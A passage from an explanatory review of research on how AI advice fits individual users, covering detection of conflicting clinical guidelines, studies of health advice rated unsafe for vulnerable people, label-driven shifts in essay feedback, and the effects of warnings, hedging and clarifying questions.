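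The count overstates the number of separate medical problems, because a single rule against using the drug in patients with low blood pressure can conflict with every rule that recommends the drug. But the method has an advantage for rare combinations because it needs only a rule about each condition, not patients who have both.

Xie and Du also compared the fully automatic system with general language models on 226 pairs of rules, 97 of which conflicted. The system found 90% of the conflicts, and 83% of the pairs it flagged were real conflicts. GPT-5, the best of the other models, found 19% of the conflicts, and 75% of its flags were correct. The system's F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.861, compared with 0.298 for GPT-5.

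That comparison favours the system, because the researchers built the test from the system's output and then had experts correct it. A conflict the system missed completely was unlikely to be in the test. Only 20 of the 97 conflicts were local. The language models also mistranslated about a fifth of the rules, most often by dropping a condition stated only in a section heading, which makes a rule apply to too many people.

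The system would probably miss the danger to the patient with A and B. It counts two rules as conflicting only if they give opposite instructions about the same drug. Here one guideline recommends a medicine for A, another recommends a different medicine for B, and neither prohibits anything. The system would miss naproxen's effect on blood pressure for the same reason, unless the blood pressure guideline ruled naproxen out. Software would need a separate list of interacting treatments to catch such cases.

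### The same advice, scored for different people

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) put 48 questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions deliberately contained no personal details, so the replies were generic. Another language model, o3, scored each reply for safety from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for an unspecified user and then for particular people. Professionals in health care and finance had written profiles of these people, whose vulnerability was low, medium or high.

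The replies scored about 5, or "safe", for an unspecified user and 5 to 6 for people with low vulnerability. The same replies scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable people, who had several problems at once, such as illness, debt and isolation.

In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the person to the question. With five facts, the score for highly vulnerable people rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score for an unspecified user. For health questions, an average of 4.5 of the five facts that users said they would be most likely to give were also among the five that professionals considered most relevant, so the remaining gap wasn't due to people mentioning the wrong things.

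Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's scores against experts' judgments. A model that has just read about someone's debts and illnesses might give a lower score to any reply. The steady or higher scores for people with low vulnerability are some evidence against this, but adding serious problems unrelated to the question would be a better check.

In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) applied the same scale to real conversations. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which included 15,555 conversations about health. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored the replies, and a conversation counted as high-risk if its worst reply scored 3 or lower. In each country, between 21% and 26% of conversations were high-risk.

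For 5,657 of these conversations, the user's earlier chats contained lasting facts relevant to health, such as a chronic illness or a medicine. The researchers compiled these facts into a profile and had Gemini score the replies again with the profile in view:

| Country | Conversations | High-risk without profile | High-risk with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,834 | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Brazil | 2,772 | 26.1% | 42.7% |
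| Nigeria | 566 | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Pakistan | 485 | 36.5% | 51.1% |

About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed low-risk, or roughly 1,000, became high-risk. Only 6% to 10% of those that had seemed high-risk became low-risk. The high-risk share rose most for fitness advice, by 26 to 30 percentage points. An exercise plan that suits most people can be dangerous for someone recovering from surgery.

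These figures are a model's ratings, not measurements of harm to patients. One of the researchers read 128 conversations that Gemini had rated high-risk without a profile and found a concrete fault in each, but no clinician checked the scores, and nobody did a similar check of the second round. Random variation between two scorings could explain some of the changes, but not why scores fell about three times as often as they rose. The 5,657 conversations were also riskier than average before Gemini saw the profiles. The profiles drew on earlier chats that ChatGPT may not have been able to see when it answered, so the study is a better measure of how well advice fitted the person than of whether ChatGPT ignored what it knew.

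Both studies show that generic advice can look safer than it is, but neither tests whether the danger comes from a combination of traits or from a single trait. A reply that recommends fasting, for example, is dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, whatever their other traits. To find dangers specific to a combination, a researcher could score each reply for a user with one trait, a user with the other, and a user with both, then look for replies that are unsafe only for the user with both.

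### Feedback that changes with a label

A model can also change its advice for one person in unhelpful ways. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four older language models, including GPT-4o, write feedback on 600 persuasive essays by eighth graders. They gave the models each essay with and without a sentence about the student, such as one saying the student had a learning disability. For each such label, they found the 20 words that best distinguished the labelled feedback and measured what share of all the feedback these words made up.

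| Label | Words that became more common | Words that became less common | Share of the 20 words, without and with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| English learner | spelling, verb, tense, plural | evidence, argument, reasoning | 4.9% and 8.7% |
| Learning disability | easier, shorter, simpler, let's | analysis, argument, reasoning | 3.3% and 6.6% |

This feedback would pass a removal test, because it changes when the label is removed. But the essay was the same each time, so the change came from an assumption about the student. An English learner with perfect spelling and thin evidence needs comments on the evidence, and the label makes those comments less likely.

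Some of the rise in the last column was inevitable because the researchers picked the 20 words from the same feedback in which they counted them. But the pattern was similar across all four models, and for the two learning labels it held for both essay topics. Writing shorter sentences can also be good advice for some students with a learning disability. The study did not examine what students learned from the feedback.

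Tan and colleagues tested each label separately, so their results don't show what feedback a model would give the student who is learning English, has a learning disability and is gifted. The first two labels each moved feedback away from argument. A label for high achievement did the opposite and added words such as "nuanced" and "expanding". The combined feedback might balance these effects, or one label might dominate. Testing all eight combinations of the three labels on the same essays would show which happens.

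*Dr. Bias* (Kondrup and Imouza, 2025) varied traits together by having a small model, Llama-3-8B, write 42,000 pieces of medical advice for imaginary patients who differed in age, sex and ethnicity. Advice for intersex patients was about two school grades harder to read than advice for men or women, and advice for Indigenous patients was harder to read than average. Nothing about these patients called for more difficult language. The largest gaps between combinations of sex and ethnicity were about twice as big as those between ethnic groups alone. As in the audit of ratings of invented Indian people, wider gaps alone don't demonstrate an interaction. Comparing 21 groups instead of 7 also makes extreme differences more likely.

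### What warnings cost

Warnings can frighten people, and people who see too many learn to ignore them. Suppose that 3 in 100 rare pairs of conditions involve a dangerous interaction. If software warned about every rare pair, 97 of every 100 warnings would be false alarms. Suppose it instead warned only when the two treatments affect the same process in the body, and this rule flagged 2 of the 3 dangerous pairs and 5 of the 97 harmless ones. Then 2 of every 7 warnings would be correct, but the software would miss one of the three dangerous pairs.

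Hedging is useful only if it is more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 20% of the time. If it adds "I may be mistaken" to every answer, the chance that a hedged answer is wrong is still 20%, so the phrase carries no information. If it hedges on 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, a hedged answer has a 43% chance of being wrong and an unhedged one 11%.

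In simple tasks, people do respond to how confidently an answer is worded. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants saw the beginning of an AI's answer to a geography question and said whether they would use it or look the answer up later. Across languages, they relied more on answers that expressed strong confidence than on those that expressed moderate or weak confidence.

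Longer medical answers seem to weaken this effect. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of health decisions, participants generally rated the chatbot as confident even when its tone was tentative. Disclaimers made them slightly more willing to seek a second opinion, but the effect varied greatly between scenarios. Participants usually recognized accurate advice but sometimes missed errors, particularly when the condition was ambiguous or seemed minor. A patient asking about a rare but harmless-sounding pair of conditions could easily miss an error for the same reasons.

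*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found no significant difference between disclaimers in small print, in bold and in a banner at the top. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. This is weak evidence because the study had only 52 participants. Participants also rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 when there was no disclaimer, so that measure can't be reliable.

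Making people more cautious doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier research in which hedging lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers, without improving accuracy. It also describes an experiment in which people followed an AI's high-confidence recommendations more often than its low-confidence ones, but their decisions were no better because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. This is a good reason to send the patient with A and B to a pharmacist, who can look up the two medicines, instead of just telling the patient to be careful.

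Explaining uncertainty clearly need not alarm people. *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* describes a randomized trial with surgical patients. One group received an explanation that information from AI may be general or uncertain, and that clinicians remain responsible for interpreting it. These patients reported less uncertainty about AI information, and more trust in their clinical team, than patients who received only supportive conversation. Members of the public who advised the researchers thought that uncertainty causes anxiety mainly when nobody explains it. The trial tested a structured explanation backed by a clinical team, so a warning on a screen might work less well.

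### Asking a question instead

A question is better than a warning when the user knows the missing fact. Suppose a patient tells a chatbot about conditions A and B but doesn't mention any medicines. Half of such patients take two medicines that lower blood pressure, and those patients have a 40% risk of a fall. The other half have a 19% risk. Without asking, the chatbot's best estimate is the average, 29.5%, which is wrong for both groups. If it asks which medicines the patient takes, it can tell which risk applies, and only the patients at 40% need the warning about blood pressure.

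Models seldom ask about facts that could make ordinary advice risky for a particular user. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models that handle both images and text a picture and a question, while hiding such facts. In one example, a user asks about a nut pastry without mentioning an allergy. The models answered straight away 86% to 99% of the time. Their answers were safer when the researchers supplied the hidden facts, so the models could use the information when they had it. The researchers designed every case to contain a hidden risk, so answering straight away would be less of a fault in everyday use.

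An assistant's questions can also make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before answering. Two of the three answers broke a requirement in the participant's instructions. People who had answered questions felt better understood, but they spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including the wrong ones. They were most likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered.

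The study didn't involve health, but the same thing could happen to the patient with A and B. After answering a question about medicines, the patient may assume that the chatbot has checked everything about them. If the patient's medicines don't both lower blood pressure, the chatbot should still mention that the medicines could interact in some other way, and that hardly any of the patients its estimate is based on had both conditions.
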